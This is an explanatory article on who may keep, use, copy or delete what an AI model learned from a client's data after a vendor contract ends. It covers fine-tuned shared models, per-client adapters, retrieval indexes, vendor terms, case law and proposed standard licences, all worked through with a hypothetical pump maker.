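# Who owns what a model learned from a client's data after the contract ends

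## What a model keeps from a client's data

Clients that buy AI services often give the vendor, the firm that trains or runs the model, their own records, such as maintenance logs, contracts, call transcripts and patient files. The vendor can store and search the records, or train a model on them so that it gets better at the work they describe. When the contract ends, the vendor can return or delete the records. But if it has trained a model on them, the training has changed the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, and that change remains. It is not settled who may keep benefiting from the change or who can put a stop to it. Contract law, copyright, database rights, trade secret law and privacy law each govern part of the question.

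### The pump maker

In *Customer data for AI use*, Evan Brown (2026) imagined a manufacturer that gives an AI vendor twenty years of equipment-failure records, along with its manuals and troubleshooting guides. Brown pointed out that a competitor would gain little from knowing that one machine failed at 3:17 p.m. on a particular Tuesday, but might gain a great deal from knowing that a certain combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history tends to occur three weeks before a failure. Models are good at learning this kind of pattern, which is found across thousands of records rather than in any single one.

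Suppose a pump maker gives a vendor twenty years of failure records under a three-year contract. The vendor serves 40 such manufacturers of equal size, so the pump maker's records make up 2.5 per cent of the records the vendor holds.

The vendor uses the pump maker's data in three ways. It fine-tunes a model, which means it trains an existing model further on a smaller, specific set of data. Here that set contains the records of all 40 clients, and they all share the resulting model. The vendor also trains an adapter for the pump maker alone. An adapter is a small, separate set of weights added to an unchanged base model. Finally, the vendor builds a retrieval index, a searchable store of the pump maker's documents. A model consults the index when it answers a question but is not trained on its contents.

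### From records to weights

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a training algorithm responds to a model's mistakes by adjusting its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the units of a network. Google's beginner course page *Linear regression* describes a loop that calculates the error, finds the direction to move each weight to reduce it, moves the weight, and repeats until further rounds hardly reduce the error.

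A model with a single weight is enough to see what happens to the records. Say it predicts how many days a pump has left from its vibration, in millimetres per second, by the rule

days left = 60 − *w* × vibration,

and *w* starts at 2. One record describes a pump that vibrated at 8 and failed after 20 days. The rule predicts 60 − 2 × 8 = 44 days, which is 24 too many, so the training program raises *w*. How far depends on the size of the error, the vibration reading and a step size that the vendor picks. With a step size of 0.005 and the usual squared error, the increase is 2 × 0.005 × 24 × 8 = 1.92, and *w* becomes 3.92. Another record, of a pump that vibrated at 5 and failed after 36 days, pushes *w* up to 4.14. After many passes over the two records *w* settles at about 4.9.

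If the vendor deletes both records, the weight is still 4.9, and the rule still gives a sensible forecast, about 31 days, for a pump that has a vibration of 6 and appears in neither record. Nobody can tell where the weight came from by looking at it. To find out what the 20-day record contributed, the vendor would have to train again without it. That gives a weight of 4.8, so the record changed the weight by about 0.1.

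Large models have billions of weights, and each training record slightly changes many of them, including ones that other records also change. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) contrasts this with a video-hosting site, which can remove a file. In a trained model, the effect of each example is spread throughout and hard to trace, so removing it means either finding and cancelling it everywhere or retraining the whole model. Researchers have since worked on shortcuts, called unlearning, with mixed results. Models can also store some passages closely enough to reproduce them, which is called memorisation, but the forecast for the pump with a vibration of 6 does not require it.

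### What the vendor can hand over or erase

The shared model is the hardest case. The vendor made it by fine-tuning a general-purpose model on data from its 40 clients. That general-purpose model had already been pre-trained on huge and varied collections of data. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes full fine-tuning as changing the existing weights Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀. ΔΦ is therefore what the model learned from the 40 clients, and the pump maker's share of it is mixed in with that of the other 39.

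A copy of the shared model would give the pump maker what the model learned from its 39 competitors' records, plus a base model that the vendor may only have licensed from someone else. Nobody can separate out the pump maker's share and hand it over. The vendor could in principle erase that share by going back to a saved copy of Φ₀ and fine-tuning again on the other 39 clients' records. But it would still need to have those records, and some of those clients may also have left and had theirs deleted. Erasure also gets harder with time, because vendors often update a model by repeated fine-tuning, with each round building on the last. To remove a client that joined three years ago, the vendor would have to restart from a version older than the client's first round.

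The adapter is a much easier object, and the reason is in its arithmetic. Hu and colleagues leave a model's original weight matrix W₀ frozen and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. The model then runs on

W = W₀ + BA.

In GPT-3, the largest model Hu and colleagues tested, with 175 billion weights, such a matrix can measure 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers. If B and A have a "rank" of 4, meaning that each is only four numbers wide, they hold 98,304 numbers in total. For all of GPT-3, the saved file shrinks from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A vendor with 40 clients would store about 351 gigabytes in all, against 14 terabytes for 40 fully fine-tuned copies. Clients seem to lose little quality. On a standard set of language tests with the smaller model RoBERTa, Hu and colleagues got an average score of 87.2 with 0.3 million trained weights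 and 86.4 with full fine-tuning of all 125 million. The method is still used in industry, for example on models for 3D printing in *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026).

To erase an adapter, the vendor subtracts BA to recover W₀ and deletes the small file. Google built a cloud service that keeps adapters separate from the base model. *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models*, Google's white paper on the service as of July 2023, describes one frozen model shared by all clients. The service kept each client's adapter in storage set aside for that client and loaded it only while answering a request. Google promised that only the client could use its adapter and that the client could delete it at any time.

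Deleting the adapter may not remove everything the vendor's models learned from the client's data. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. If the vendor had used the pump maker's adapter to produce training examples for the shared model, the shared model would keep what it learned from them after the adapter was deleted. A client that wants the vendor to keep nothing learned from its data has to ask how the vendor used the adapter's outputs, as well as the client's records.

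An adapter is a small file that is easy to hand over, but it does nothing without its base model. Thinking Machines' *Merge into a HuggingFace Model*, a guide for users of the company's training service Tinker, has the user download the adapter and merge it into the same base model it came from. The user can do this because the base model in the guide's example, Qwen, is open for anyone to download. If the pump maker's vendor built on a model that it keeps to itself, the pump maker would receive a 35-megabyte file it could not use.

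Many clients can therefore use a tuned model but don't get a copy of it. OpenAI tells business clients that their custom models "are yours alone to use", and it does not share them with anyone else. Clients can use these models only as long as OpenAI runs the base model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a running list of retirements, the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 will shut down on 23 October 2026, and from 6 January 2027 even active clients of the self-serve fine-tuning platform will be unable to start new training jobs. A client in that position can keep its training data and train a different model elsewhere, but it has to pay for the work again.

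Some designs go further and treat a copy in the client's hands as a security failure. *VeilTune* (2026) is a training scheme for two parties, one with private data and one with a private adapter. The data owner never sees the adapter trained on its data, and the other party receives the finished adapter. The scheme is also meant to prevent the data owner from building a model that gives the same predictions.

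The retrieval index involves no learning in the sense of the pump example. The vendor typically cuts the documents into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. When an engineer asks why a seal keeps leaking, the system finds the nearest passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The model's weights never change, so if the vendor deletes the index, the model has no more access to the pump maker's documents than it had before the contract. The vendor can also return the passages easily, though the embeddings work only with the model that computed them.

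Lawyers have begun to ask about these differences before their clients sign. *Key Considerations When Allowing a Vendor to Train Its AI Models* (2026), a checklist from the law firm Morgan Lewis, covers whether the vendor trains shared or dedicated models, whether it relies on a third party's base model, and whether it can retrain or purge a trained model on request. The pump maker's vendor could do this for the adapter, and might be able to do it for the shared model, but at great expense.

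### Five rights inside "ownership"

In a second article, *The enterprise AI legal issue you probably are not thinking about yet* (2026), Brown describes a vendor that returns all of a client's data but still has a system that has learned something about the client. He doubts that "who owns it?" is the right question about what the system learned, since lawyers would first have to say what kind of thing it is. He places embeddings and retrieval indexes in the same uncertain position between the client's data and the vendor's technology, so their legal classification may be unclear even if they are easy to delete.

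It helps to replace "ownership" with the separate rights that people usually mean by it. There are at least five:

- To go on using the learning. The vendor has this right if it may keep running the shared model after the pump maker leaves. The pump maker has it if it may still send questions to its adapter.
- To stop others from using it. The pump maker needs this one if it does not want 39 rivals to get better failure forecasts out of its twenty years of records, an effect that Brown calls a "knowledge leak".
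- To take a copy away, in a form that runs.
- To have the learning deleted, which for the shared model means retraining or some substitute for it.
- To share in the proceeds, for instance through a lower fee or a percentage of what the vendor earns from the improved model.

The right to use a model, the right to keep others from using it, and possession of a copy often don't go together. OpenAI promises that a client can use its custom model and that other clients can't, but it does not promise the client a copy. Under VeilTune, the party that supplied the data gets no copy, and the scheme itself gives it no right to use the resulting model.

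The closest published parallel to this list is in the *ALI/ELI Principles for a Data Economy* (2023), which two law-reform bodies, the American Law Institute and the European Law Institute, wrote to guide courts, legislators and people who draft contracts. The Principles are not binding by themselves. The data rights they set out include rights to access data, to move it elsewhere, to make the firm that controls it stop an activity or erase the data, and, rarely, to receive a share of profits. Without a contract or statute that provides for a share, a party gets one only if its contribution was irreplaceable or took significant effort or expense, the profits are exceptionally high, and it could not bargain effectively at the time. The pump maker might meet the effort condition, but a firm that negotiated a three-year contract would struggle to show that it could not bargain effectively.

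Under these Principles, the outcome depends on whether one treats the vendor as a processor or the 40 manufacturers as members of a data pool. A processor is a firm that handles data on another's behalf. By default, it hands over the results of the processing when the contract ends and then erases what it still holds. During the contract it may use the data for itself only as far as reasonably necessary to improve the service in question, and without harming the client's legitimate interests. If the vendor is a processor, the pump maker has a good claim to the adapter and an argument against the shared model. A member that leaves a data pool gets its original data back, but data derived from it stays in the pool unless it is essentially identical to the original. The member may also take a copy of anything derived wholly or in substantial part from its data, which would again cover the adapter.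 It is unclear whether one fortieth counts as a substantial part of the shared model, and the pool is only an analogy, because the 40 manufacturers never made an agreement with one another.

The Principles may not cover weights. They define derived data as data that comes from processing other data, and weights fit that wording. But they exclude "functional" data, whose main purpose is to deliver a functionality, such as computer programs. A model that forecasts pump failures looks a lot like functional data.

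No single body of law covers all five rights. A contract can allocate any of them between the pump maker and the vendor, but it does not ordinarily bind outsiders. Copyright can stop others from copying the wording of the manuals, but as Brown notes, it does not protect facts, however much work it took to gather them. European law adds a database right, which the United States lacks. Trade secret law can stop someone from using information that its holder has kept secret. Privacy law can require deletion to protect the people whose details are in the records, regardless of what the two companies prefer.

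So more than one rule can decide what happens to the pump maker's adapter when the contract ends. The contract might give the pump maker sole use of the adapter without mentioning a copy, while the vendor has a duty to a technician named in the repair logs to delete personal data. For such conflicts, the American Law Institute and European Law Institute recommend applying first the rules that the parties cannot contract out of, then the contract, and then the law's default terms.

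## Clauses that let a vendor learn, or forbid it

If the pump maker and its vendor disagree over the shared model, their lawyers will probably start with the contract's definitions. Many clauses that allocate rights to what a model learned don't mention its weights. They let the vendor use "customer data" for certain purposes, or give one side the "improvements", and the definitions determine whether those terms cover a trained model.

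### What counts as the client's data

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines "Customer Content" narrowly. In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, the term means what a client submits and the responses it gets back, which excludes model weights. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* extend the definition to the records a client supplies for fine-tuning, but name the resulting model separately, as a "Fine-Tuned Model". The pump maker would therefore keep its rights in the failure records and own the forecasts, but nothing in these terms would make it the owner of the adapter.

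Clients can ask for a broader definition. National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026), a drafting guide for companies that buy AI services, recommends one that includes data "derived from the customer's use of the services". With that wording, the pump maker could argue that the adapter is its own data. The pump maker and the other 39 clients could each try the same argument on the shared model.

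Vendors often classify part of what they collect as usage data, and the same guide warns that they tend to claim the right to use it as they like. Anthropic (2024) defined the category narrowly in its terms for clients on Google's cloud platform, giving the volume of a client's usage as an example and stating that "Usage Data excludes Customer Content". A looser definition could give the vendor much more, such as the clicks the pump maker's engineers make to dismiss a false alarm or confirm a leaking seal. Each click marks a forecast as right or wrong, and a vendor can train on forecasts marked this way.

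Feedback clauses have a similar effect. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement lets the company "use and exploit Feedback without restriction or compensation". OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* mentions giving feedback in the company's testing tool as one way for clients to opt in to training. An engineer who corrects the model by writing "wrong, it was the bearing" may be passing on a little of the pump maker's expertise under different terms from those that protect the repair logs.

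On derived data, Morgan Lewis' *Structuring Rights to AI/ML Outputs, Insights, and Improvements* suggests that the parties may agree that the client still owns its data after the vendor has reformatted it for a model. But the law firm points out that a vendor could use the records to generate a roughly equivalent synthetic dataset, and then would hardly need the originals. The pump maker's vendor could return all twenty years of records and keep training on synthetic records of pumps that fail in the same ways. To prevent this, the definition of derived data has to cover synthetic data as well as copies.

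### Permission to improve the services

Software vendors asked for the right to use client data to improve their products well before they trained language models on it. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) traces the present problem to that older wording. According to *Contracting for AI Model Training*, a guide from the law firm Venable, permission to process data to "improve", "build" or "enhance" services can authorise training.

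How far the permission goes depends on what "the services" means. If it means the failure forecasts that the vendor sells to all 40 manufacturers, the clause covers the shared model. If it means only the service to the pump maker, the clause covers little more than the adapter. Morgan Lewis advises clients to consider asking explicitly for the narrower permission, by limiting the vendor to "customer-specific model improvements".

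Some vendors' terms explicitly allow training, with conditions. The AI terms that IPsoft (2024), an automation software company, added to its cloud agreements let the provider use inputs and outputs "to train or otherwise improve the AI Features", but only after aggregating them and removing anything that identifies the client, its users or anyone else.

This would do little to protect the pump maker's knowledge. The combination of readings that Brown described as a warning of failure identifies nobody, so the vendor could strip out every name and serial number and still teach the pattern to the shared model. Venable makes the general point that de-identified data can still be confidential or valuable. Read literally, the IPsoft condition restricts the adapter more than the shared model, because a vendor trains an adapter on one client's records without aggregating them with anyone else's.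 The vendor would need another permission for that training, such as its general right to provide the service the client ordered.

ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a negotiating playbook from a contract-software company, reports that buyers want complete control over training and that suppliers often resist giving up anonymised or aggregated data. Its compromise is to let the supplier have aggregated, de-identified *usage* data, which is much less than IPsoft's terms allow, since those terms include the inputs and outputs themselves.

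A client that refuses all training also loses a benefit, since, as Venable notes, a pre-trained model that never trains on client data doesn't memorise it but doesn't improve over time either. Many vendors offer a private copy that learns from only one client, sometimes at a higher price. The pump maker's adapter is a low-cost version of this.

### Who owns the improvements

An assignment clause transfers ownership of what the work produces, and it can favour either side. Morgan Lewis suggests that the parties might start by agreeing that the vendor owns the model as it was before any exposure to the client's data, including the pre-trained weights. They would then have to settle who owns the improvements, and the firm expects a long discussion if the client's data is central to the fine-tuning.

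Under an older version of Google Cloud's terms, copied in the Japanese post *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)* ("Google's terms of use for AI/ML services"), Google owns the intellectual property in its pre-trained models and in the versions fine-tuned for clients. But only the client may use its fine-tuned model, and Google may not access or use it even after the contract ends. Google would therefore own the pump maker's adapter, but the restriction on use would protect the pump maker. Owning the adapter would add little to that protection unless the pump maker could also take a copy.

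Companies that supply data sometimes ask to own everything made with it. *The Pre/Post-Training Boundary Should Govern IP in Industry-Academia ML Collaborations* (Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov, 2026) quotes the first draft of an agreement between a university team and an online marketplace, under which the marketplace would have owned "all results, reports, analytical models, inventions, software or methodologies developed during the research". If the pump maker's vendor signed something similar, the pump maker would own the adapter. It would also have a claim to the shared model, as would every other client with the same clause. A vendor cannot assign one whole model to 40 companies, so a vendor that depends on a shared model can hardly agree to this.

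Clients usually get ownership of the outputs, with a restriction. OpenAI assigns its rights in outputs to the client but, with some exceptions, forbids it to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with OpenAI's products. Anthropic bars clients from using its services to train competing models. A pump-failure forecaster probably doesn't compete with a general-purpose model, but a client that plans to train a replacement on its tuned model's answers before leaving the vendor should still check this clause first.

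### Bans on training

The largest AI developers promise not to train on business clients' data unless the client agrees. Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". OpenAI "will not use Customer Content to develop or improve the Services" unless the client explicitly agrees.

OpenAI's promise and Anthropic's ban use different verbs. If an engineer read the pump maker's prompts to design a better test for the next model, OpenAI's promise would forbid it, but Anthropic's ban would not, because no training is involved. Anthropic also treats client content as confidential information that it may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract, which probably rules out this use too.

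A total ban on training would also rule out the adapter. Anthropic therefore adds an exception for fine-tuning, "provided that the training conducted is solely for Customer's use", which permits the adapter but not the shared model. A client can give up this protection by turning on Development Partner Mode, which lets Anthropic train its models on what the client submits.

One Google Cloud clause covers training both a client's adapter and the shared model. *Clarification on Training Restriction Clause in GCP Terms*, a question msamo posted on a Google forum, quotes the clause as requiring the client's "prior permission or instruction" before Google trains or fine-tunes a model on the client's data. An order for an adapter is an instruction, while a client that wanted to help train the shared model would have to give permission. msamo asked how to check whether anyone at the company had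 already given permission, which is a sensible question in a large firm where many employees can change settings.

| Provider | Training on business data by default | How the client can allow more | A model tuned for one client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Development Partner Mode | Training only for that client's use |
| OpenAI | No | Explicit agreement | Only that client may use it |
| Google Cloud | No | Permission or instruction | Only that client may use it; Google owns the intellectual property (older terms) |

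Legal Evolution's *Fine Print Face-Off* (2024) compared the commercial terms of six AI developers. Amazon Web Services, Google and Mistral agreed not to use inputs or outputs to improve their services, but did not explicitly agree to keep them confidential. Cohere's contracts gave it broad rights to use what clients entered.

Terms also change. Anthropic may update its terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. PYMNTS reports that in February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned that a business may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it collects data under one set of privacy promises and then quietly rewrites them to allow AI training.

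A ban's protection also depends on what happens when the vendor breaks it. Anthropic's terms limit each side's liability to the previous 12 months' fees and exclude lost profits. If the vendor had such a clause and trained the shared model on the pump maker's records anyway, the pump maker would lose its lead over 39 rivals, and a year's fees might cover little of that loss. The pump maker would do better to ask for an order stopping the vendor, which Anthropic's terms leave open. OpenAI has a similar 12-month cap but lifts it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which could include deliberate training in breach of the contract.

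### How common broad data rights are

The most quoted figure on AI contracts gives a different impression from the large developers' terms. In March 2025, Mack reported in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* that 92 per cent of AI vendor contracts claimed rights to use data beyond what the service needs, compared with a market average of 63 per cent. The data came from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts. Mack is now its chief executive, according to its author page, *Olga Mack*.

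Mack compared "a sampling" of contracts from AI vendors with ordinary software-as-a-service agreements. Mack had access to data on thousands of IT contracts but did not give the number of AI contracts, which may have been small. The article's percentages for AI vendors are 92, 88, 38, 33 and 17. The smallest sample that would produce all of them is 24 contracts (22, 21, 9, 8 and 4), though some larger ones would too. If the sample was 24 contracts chosen at random, the true share behind the 92 per cent figure would probably lie between about 74 and 98 per cent, still above the market average. But there is no sign that the sample was random. TermScout draws on publicly posted terms and anonymised contracts, and posted terms are what a vendor offers before a large client starts to negotiate.

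The 92 per cent may also include vendors that don't train on client data, since a right to use data beyond what the service needs could be a right to compile industry benchmarks or look for abuse. Mack wrote that many of the contracts allow retraining or even competitive intelligence, but didn't say how many. Even a vendor that promises not to train may claim other uses. For certain models, for instance, Anthropic may keep and review inputs and outputs for safety, even where it had promised a client not to retain them. So the figure is good evidence that AI vendors ask for broader rights to data than other software vendors do, but weak evidence of how many train shared models.

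TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* explains that the company leaves AI clauses out of its favourability scores because there is no market standard to compare them with. Some vendors prohibit training, some reserve broad rights to improve the service, some allow training on aggregated data only, and many contracts don't mention training. Clients seem to be raising the subject earlier. TermScout's *Contract Signals Report* (2026) found "no model training" language in 27 per cent of technology-sector non-disclosure agreements, which companies often sign before they discuss a service contract.

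### Silence and vague words

TermScout lists several ways to read a contract that doesn't mention training. The vendor may be free to train because nothing forbids it, or barred from training because the client never gave permission. Perhaps neither side thought about AI when they signed, or nobody can tell without knowing more.

If a contract doesn't mention training the shared model, a court would look first for a limit elsewhere in the contract on the purposes for which the vendor may use the data. Confidentiality clauses usually contain one, and if the vendor may use confidential records only to perform the contract, it may not train the shared model on them. Anthropic's terms also exclude any rights "by implication or otherwise" beyond those they state. The default rules of the American Law Institute and European Law Institute are slightly more favorable to vendors, since they allow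 a processor some use of the data to improve the service.

Without such limits, the vendor may claim an implied licence, which is permission that a court infers from what the parties did. In the English case *Ray v Classic FM* (1998), Robin Ray, an expert on classical music, had catalogued and rated recordings for a radio station under a contract that did not deal with copyright. The station then wanted to license the resulting database to stations abroad. The judge held that its implied licence covered only what it needed for its own broadcasting in the UK. On that approach, the vendor could use the pump maker's manuals to run the service and train the adapter that the pump maker had ordered, but not to improve a product for its competitors.

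An American case, *Asset Marketing Systems v. Gagnon* (2008), is better for vendors. A programmer wrote software for a company and told it to stop using the software after they parted. A federal appeals court found that the company had an unlimited implied licence, which the programmer couldn't revoke because the company had paid for the work. The pump maker's vendor would cite this case if it had given a discount in return for the records. The comparison would be weak if the pump maker had paid the full price and handed over its records only to get forecasts.

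Both cases were about copyright. The vendor needs no copyright licence for bare vibration readings, so the pump maker would have to rely mainly on the confidentiality clause to protect them.

Old permissions to "improve the services" raise a different problem, because they do grant the vendor something. In 1939 Igor Stravinsky licensed Disney to use *The Rite of Spring* in a motion picture, *Fantasia*, and decades later Disney sold the film on video. A federal appeals court held in *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* (1998) that the licence was more reasonably read to include video, so Stravinsky should have negotiated an exclusion if he wanted one. A vendor could argue that a 2019 clause likewise covers model training unless the client negotiated an exclusion. The pump maker could reply that video was a new way to deliver the same film to the same audience, while training a model for the pump maker's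 rivals gives its records to people who were never meant to benefit from them.

If both readings still seem possible, a court may prefer the one that is worse for whoever wrote the clause. California's Civil Code contains this rule, but the US Supreme Court described it in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019) as a last resort for when ordinary methods of interpretation fail. The rule would help a pump maker that had accepted the vendor's standard form more than one whose lawyers had rewritten the contract. Vendors can also try to exclude the rule, as Anthropic does by stating that its terms apply "with neither party considered the drafter".

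### Attempts at standard terms

Several groups have tried to replace vague words with standard categories. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published its *Contract Guidelines on Utilization of AI and Data* in June 2018 and updated them in December 2019. The guidelines divide an AI project into separate items, including the raw data, the training dataset, the training program and the trained model. The trained model consists of an inference program and the trained parameters, or weights. The parties can therefore allocate rights to the weights separately from rights to the software that runs them.

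METI also separates ownership from conditions of use. Its model development contract has alternative clauses that give copyright to the vendor, to the client or to both jointly. The parties then agree on how each may use an item, including for what purpose and how long, whether it may license the item to others, and how they share any profits. The guidelines also cover models that a vendor derives from the original by further training or distillation. The pump maker could get exclusive use of the adapter's weights while the vendor kept its inference program. For the shared model, the pump maker might accept the vendor's ownership in return for a lower fee or a period in which the vendor would not sell the improved forecasts to named rivals. In February 2025 METI added a checklist for contracts about using and developing AI.

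A year after METI's first version, Benjamin, Gagnon and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses*, proposed the Montreal Data License. Several of them worked at Element AI, a Canadian AI company. They complained that licences grant a right to "use" data without regard to what that means for a model, and they broke the right into parts. If the pump maker licensed its records under this scheme, the vendor's position would depend on which part it got:

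- With benchmarking rights, the vendor could train a model on the records to see how well it performs, and would then have to delete the trained weights.
- With research rights, it could keep the trained model and experiment with it, but could not sell forecasts.
- With internal use, it could rely on the forecasts in its own business, for example to decide which spare parts to stock.
- With output commercialisation, it could sell forecasts to other manufacturers but could not give them the model. This is the right that a vendor with a shared model needs.
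- With model commercialisation, it could sell copies of the model.

The pump maker could also limit the outputs to named parties. If it named only itself, the output rights would amount to a licence for an adapter.

The scheme's rights describe what the licensee may do but not for how long, so the parties would still have to agree on what happens when the contract ends. Benjamin and colleagues are also inconsistent about what a vendor may keep after benchmarking. Their definition forbids it to carry over "weights, code or architecture", but in their stock-trading example, a licensee may freely use the versions of its architecture that it tried out on the data. TermScout still sees no market standard, so the licence evidently hasn't become one for AI services.

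In May 2026, Bergemann and two colleagues, one of whom works at eBay, proposed a simpler rule for research that universities and companies do together. They had spent months on dozens of drafts before a project to build an AI negotiator could begin. Under their template, the university owns everything not trained on the company's data, including architectures, training code, untrained weights, and models trained only on public or simulated data. The company owns weights trained on its data. The researchers may use those weights to evaluate their methods and publish the results, but may not release or sell the weights. The company has thirty days to check a paper for leaked information and can ask for a delay of up to ninety days to protect a patent.

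The rule also works for fine-tuning. If the project starts from a public model, that model stays public and the fine-tuned version belongs to the company, because ownership depends on whether the weights have been exposed to the company's data. The pump maker would therefore own the adapter's B and A, and whoever owned W₀ before would still own it.

The rule doesn't transfer well to the shared model, which has been exposed to 40 companies' data and under the rule would belong to all of them. Enforcement would also be harder. Bergemann and colleagues expect training to happen on the company's own servers, where transfer logs record what has left. A commercial vendor normally trains on its own servers, so the pump maker would have to trust the vendor or negotiate a right to audit. The bargain suits universities because researchers want to publish and don't need to own the trained weights, whereas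 the pump maker's vendor needs to own them because they are its product.

### When the licence ends

A survival clause lists the terms that outlast the contract. Anthropic's list includes confidentiality but not the section with the training ban, although it adds "any provision or condition that must survive to fulfill its essential purpose". OpenAI's list omits both the training ban and the confidentiality section. The omissions matter less because OpenAI must delete a former client's content within thirty days, with some exceptions, and can't train on deleted content.

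Survival clauses matter more if the vendor had permission to train. Suppose the contract let the vendor use the pump maker's data to improve its services during the three-year term but did not cover the time after. When the term ends, the vendor must stop training on the records. It may also have to stop running the shared model, depending on whether running a trained model still counts as using the data.

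The vendor would say that running the trained model doesn't use the client's data. In the model with one weight, a forecast needs only the current vibration reading and *w*, and the program never opens the two records that produced *w*. Under definitions like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, client content means inputs and outputs, and weights are neither. The vendor could add that if running the model did count as use, it would have to withdraw or retrain the model every time one of the 40 clients left, even though the other 39 were still paying for it. A client that knowingly agreed to shared training can hardly have expected that.

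The pump maker would answer that the 20-day record moved *w* by 0.1, and that every forecast the vendor sells still contains that 0.1. If the contract's definition of client data includes derived data, the weights may themselves be client data, and running the model uses them. The Montreal Data License gives this side some support, because under it the owner of the data grants the right to exploit a trained model. A confidentiality clause that survives the contract may also help. Anthropic's version exempts information that the recipient developed independently, "without use of Confidential Information", and a vendor could not say that of a model trained on the client's records. If the model has memorised a passage from the pump maker's manuals, it can reproduce that passage when a competitor asks the right question.

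Under ordinary wording, the vendor probably has the stronger case for general patterns in the shared model, such as the relation between vibration and failure. Its case is much weaker for passages the model can reproduce, or where the contract defines client data to include whatever the vendor derives from it. The adapter is easier to settle, because if the vendor had permission to train it only for the pump maker, running it for anyone else would break that condition, whatever "use" means. The parties can avoid most of this argument by stating in the contract whether the vendor may keep running each model after the term, and for whom.

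## Clauses for the end of the contract

Termination clauses tend to cover accounts and files in detail but barely address trained models. The law firm Foley & Lardner complains in *AI Contracts in Health Care*, its guide for companies that sell medical AI, that too many contracts don't address what happens to data, models and outputs after termination. It suggests that the parties agree on whether the vendor may keep using data it already has, whether any rights to trained models survive, and what the vendor must destroy, de-identify or return.

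### The last day

Suppose the pump maker's contract ends on 31 March and has the same termination clause as OpenAI's services agreement. The pump maker's right to use the service ends immediately, so from 1 April its engineers can't send readings to the adapter. Any unpaid part of a minimum spend it committed to becomes due, unless the pump maker ended the contract because the vendor broke it. The vendor has thirty days to delete the pump maker's content. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, found the thirty-day rule still in place in August.

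Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals* recommends softening this with a transition period, transition help at pre-agreed rates, and a limited period in which the old service keeps running. The firm suggests that clients ask, before signing, what they would need from the vendor to switch within 90 to 180 days.

OpenAI's main agreement has no step for returning data. Under its separate data processing addendum, OpenAI (2025) returns or deletes "Customer Data" as the client instructs, but there the term means only personal data. If the pump maker's vendor used the same definition, the pump maker could demand the repair logs that name a technician, but probably not the vibration readings. The pump maker would do better to export everything before 31 March.

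The prepared training data may be more useful to export than the original records. To train an adapter, somebody has to clean the records, match each failure to the readings that came before it, and label the result. If the vendor did that work, the pump maker could get back all twenty years of raw logs and still have to repeat months of preparation. Morgan Lewis therefore lists fine-tuning datasets among the things to export, at least where the client owns or supplied them. The client can't count on the base model's provider to have a copy. For example, Amazon keeps none of the training data once a fine-tuning job on its Bedrock service is complete, according to AWS's guide *Encryption of custom models*.

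Clients may also have to delete things when a contract ends. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), for example, require them to permanently delete any OpenAI software they installed on their own machines.

### Why vendors keep data for a while

Few vendors can delete everything on 1 April. They back up their systems regularly, and removing one client's files from every old backup is slow and may damage the other data. It is easier to wait until new backups overwrite the old ones. The pump maker should ask how long that takes, and whether the vendor would delete the records again if it restored an old backup in the meantime.

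Vendors also keep some data to detect abuse. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon stores the inputs and outputs of certain models for this purpose. OpenAI may keep content it considers abusive, regardless of the rest of its agreement.

Litigation is another reason a vendor may keep data. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence, a duty called a legal hold, and a court can penalise it for losing electronic records. OpenAI's deletion promise has an exception for anything the law requires it to retain.

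In 2025 that exception affected a large share of OpenAI's users. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that people had erased themselves (Gross, 2026, *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*). The order also covered businesses that used OpenAI's API, unless OpenAI had agreed to store nothing for them. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement that ended the duty for new logs as of 26 September, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved and those from accounts the publishers had flagged.

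If the pump maker's vendor had sent its questions through that interface in the summer of 2025, OpenAI would have kept them because of an unrelated lawsuit. Nobody would have broken a promise, as long as the vendor's own contract had the same exception. In such a case, the safest option is not to store the data at all.

A legal hold requires the vendor to keep data but doesn't permit the vendor to train on it. OpenAI's data processing addendum requires the company to isolate personal data that it must retain and protect that data from other processing. The pump maker could ask for the same treatment of its machine records.

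The pump maker might sometimes want a hold itself. If it suspects that the vendor trained the shared model without permission, the best evidence is probably the vendor's copy of the records and its training logs. Deleting the records after thirty days would destroy part of that evidence, so the pump maker should ask the vendor in writing, before the deadline, to preserve the records and logs. OpenAI's agreement allows for this by letting the client agree in writing to a later deletion.

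### What a deletion certificate proves

Once the retention periods end, the vendor may have to certify deletion. Morgan Lewis recommends written certification and advises clients to extend the deletion duty to backups and subcontractors where feasible.

A certificate can only confirm what the deletion clause required. If the clause covers only the failure records, the vendor can truthfully certify that it deleted them while the shared model trained on them still makes forecasts for 39 competitors. A more useful certificate would list each adapter and each version of the shared model that the vendor trained on the records, and what happened to each.

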